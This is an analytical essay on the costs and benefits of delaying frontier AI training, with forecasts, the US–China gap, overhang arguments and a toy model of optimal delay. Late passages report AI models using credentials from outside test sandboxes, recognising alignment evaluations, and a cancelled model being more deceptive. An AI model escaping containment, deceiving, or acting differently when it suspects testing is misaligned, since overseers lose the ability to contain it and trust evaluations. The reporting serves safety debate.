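| Length of wait, applied throughout | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 months later | 126 days later |

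The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock's own runs of the group's model, reported in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). The other figures are Lifland's, and those for 60 days are the lower ends of his estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days. During the wait, researchers continue with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. If the effect grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of almost six months. Lifland and his co-authors have suggested a nine-month wait.

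In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 km/h, and that the only safe course is to stop.

All of these figures depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the group's model by assuming that AI gets better much more slowly at judging whether good test scores reflect real value. This one debatable assumption moved the forecast date for automating nearly all expert work from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, which is far longer than any of the waits in the table.

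A delay can also help without changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic delays pretraining to improve its security, thieves are less likely to steal the resulting model, even if the next model arrives on schedule.

### Benefits that arrive late

The most serious argument for speed is that people die while waiting for better technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that a world without superintelligence has dangers of its own. The choice is therefore between the risks of developing superintelligence and the risks of going without it.

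Those deaths come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the people now alive. If superintelligence would immediately prevent all of them, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would exist only if humanity survives. It also overstates how quickly AI could prevent deaths, since new treatments need trials and hospitals need time to adopt them.

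A short delay also does little harm. If six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, it probably postpones medical breakthroughs by about as long. A critic therefore can't easily argue that such a delay is both useless for safety and disastrous for patients.

Slower training also leaves people free to use existing AI. IFP, a think tank that promotes technological progress, warns against slowing AI lightly. It proposes waiting until automated research crosses a defined danger threshold, then giving developers incentives to shift computing and talent to other work, such as new applications of existing AI.

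### Learning from real use

Developers discover some faults only when people use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This is a good reason to release a model gradually, but a weaker reason to train the next one quickly, because a developer that waits longer between models has more time to learn from each.

Regulators also have to learn what developers know. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) note that the people best placed to discover a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little reason to report their beliefs honestly. Koh and Sanguanmoo link their proposed solution to regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out a technology under supervision. A sandbox could let officials learn from real use before a general release.

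### How long is the US lead?

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. In November, Amodei said the US lead was rarely more than six to 12 months. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricted chips and copying.

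Other reports describe a smaller gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking, so a country can be level in one skill and well behind in another. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, though even a small difference in scores can take months to close.

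tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Some Chinese progress depends on US work. Chinese developers can train models on the answers of better US models, a technique called distillation, and can use smuggled chips or stolen research. Lifland and his co-authors therefore expect a US slowdown to slow China too, since there would be less to copy.

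Some invented numbers suggest how much this matters. Suppose both countries now progress at the same speed, with the United States eight months ahead. If US developers halved their speed and China kept its current speed, China would catch up in 16 months. US developers would then be eight months behind their original schedule, so the slowdown would have gained eight months, the length of the original lead. If the loss of US models to copy also slowed China by a quarter, catching up would take 32 months and the slowdown would gain 16 months.

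Amodei's "extra year or two" is therefore hard to get from a US slowdown unless China slows down too. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on US models. Chinese developers also have far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). This handicap would remain if Chinese developers had less to copy from US models, and export controls could make it worse.

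### Less careful rivals

A careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with a 20% risk of disaster if Anthropic develops AI quickly and a 40% risk if a rival does. He argues that, on those numbers, it would be a mistake for Anthropic to stop alone.

Whether delaying is a bad bet depends on what the delay achieves. A delay that halves Anthropic's own risk to 10% lowers the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of getting there first stays below one in three. A short delay with a large safety benefit could meet that condition, but a long delay by one company probably could not. An agreement or law that covers every developer would remove most of the problem, which is why Amodei and Lifland want one and the employees' petition calls for one.

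### Chips and discoveries that pile up

Some critics fear that AI would advance suddenly after a pause, because chip makers would keep producing chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, and developers could then use both at once. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, argues that nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such fast progress. In one model, ronbodkin assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year, so a developer might have nearly three times as much after a year's pause.

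According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a leap of this kind can happen only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and progress can then return to roughly where it would have been without the limit. A government could prevent the leap by raising the limit gradually, but pressure from companies with idle machines might make that difficult.

Larsen and his co-authors accept that almost every way of slowing AI, including their own proposals, builds up some unused potential. They think this does more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. They would also limit research into better training methods, because otherwise a thief or a developer that broke the rules could immediately use any discoveries that had been left unused.

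Other supporters of fast development fear that progress would not restart at all after a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on rapidly growing investment, and that a pause would probably scare investors away for a long time. If so, little hardware would pile up during the pause, so a pause is unlikely to cause both a large hardware buildup and a long loss of investment. A slowdown that let developers keep selling existing models would frighten investors less than a complete halt.

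### Models of the best delay

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly society should adopt a productive new technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, some industries cannot switch back to the old technology if a disaster occurs. As time passes without one, people become more confident that the new technology is safe.

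Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is harmful, and that a harmful technology has a 50% chance of causing a disaster each year. After three years without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful falls to 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should usually adopt slowly at first and speed up as it learns. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly.

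Their model is about using a technology, whereas the current dispute is mainly about building more capable AI. Society could keep AI out of hospitals and power stations while developers kept training better systems. Waiting for signs of harm also works badly if the first clear sign is a catastrophe.

A simpler example treats delay as time in which researchers reduce the risk. Suppose each year of delay costs an amount B, and a failure costs 100B. The probability of failure after T years is 0.1 × e^(−kT), where k is how quickly safety work reduces the risk. The expected total cost is

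C(T) = BT + 100B × 0.1e^(−kT) = B(T + 10e^(−kT))

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss from failure by more than it costs. The two are equal when 10ke^(−kT) = 1, so the best delay is

T = ln(10k) / k

If k is 0.1 or less, the best delay is zero, because even the first year of work reduces the expected loss by no more than B.

| k | Time to halve the risk | Best delay | Risk left after the delay | Total expected cost |
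|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | None | 10% | 10B |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 5% | 8.5B |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 3.2 years | 2% | 5.2B |
| 1 | 8 months | 2.3 years | 1% | 3.3B |
| 2 | 4 months | 1.5 years | 0.5% | 2.0B |

Whether to wait at all depends on how productively researchers use the time. The best delay is longest, at about 3.7 years, when k, which measures that productivity, is about 0.27. At higher values of k, the best delay is shorter because the researchers finish sooner.

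The best delay also depends on the cost of failure and the initial risk. A failure cost of 100B is fairly close to the earlier comparison of deaths, in which extinction would kill about 130 times as many people as a year's delay. Someone who also counts future generations might set the cost at 10,000B. The best delay would then be 12 years with k = 0.5, and 46 years with k = 0.1. But if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 10%, and failure still cost 100B, the best delay would be zero with k = 0.5. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey in which experts' and forecasters' estimates of AI's most extreme risks differed about a hundredfold between the 25th and 75th percentiles. People can therefore agree about how well safety research is going and still reach opposite conclusions about delay.

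### How fast does safety work reduce the risk?

Amodei's claim implies a fairly high k. If two years of work cut the risk by three quarters, k would be about 0.7, and the best delay in the example would be about 2.8 years. Nobody can measure k directly, because the catastrophe has not happened and researchers don't know how likely it is, so they can only measure particular faults.

Some faults have declined quickly. In tests inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), Anthropic's Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the risk of catastrophe fell at that rate, k would be about 6 and the best delay would be about eight months.

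But the newer model may partly have learned to recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Its good behaviour in evaluations is therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Progress has also been uneven across the industry. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessors.

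AI could raise k by doing safety research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can speed up safety work when researchers already know what the fault is and how to measure it, but weaker evidence about large models or faults nobody has identified yet.

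Choosing what to work on seems harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of safety projects. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model could score about 60% by luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. Humans may therefore still have to decide which problems matter, and a delay gives them more time to do it.

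Risk can also rise while safety research advances, because models become more capable. Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models rose during 2026. In the example, only safety research advances during the delay, so k measures the benefit of that research alone. A developer that delays pretraining but keeps improving its models in other ways gets less of that benefit.

Better models may also make safety research more productive, so the timing of a delay matters. If researchers could reduce the risk at k = 0.1 with 2023's models and can do so at k = 0.7 with today's, the best delay in the example would have been zero in 2023 and would be almost three years now. This is the strongest version of Amodei's argument. It could also justify postponing the delay a little longer, until models are even better at research, but only if developers can tell when to stop before those models become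 dangerous.
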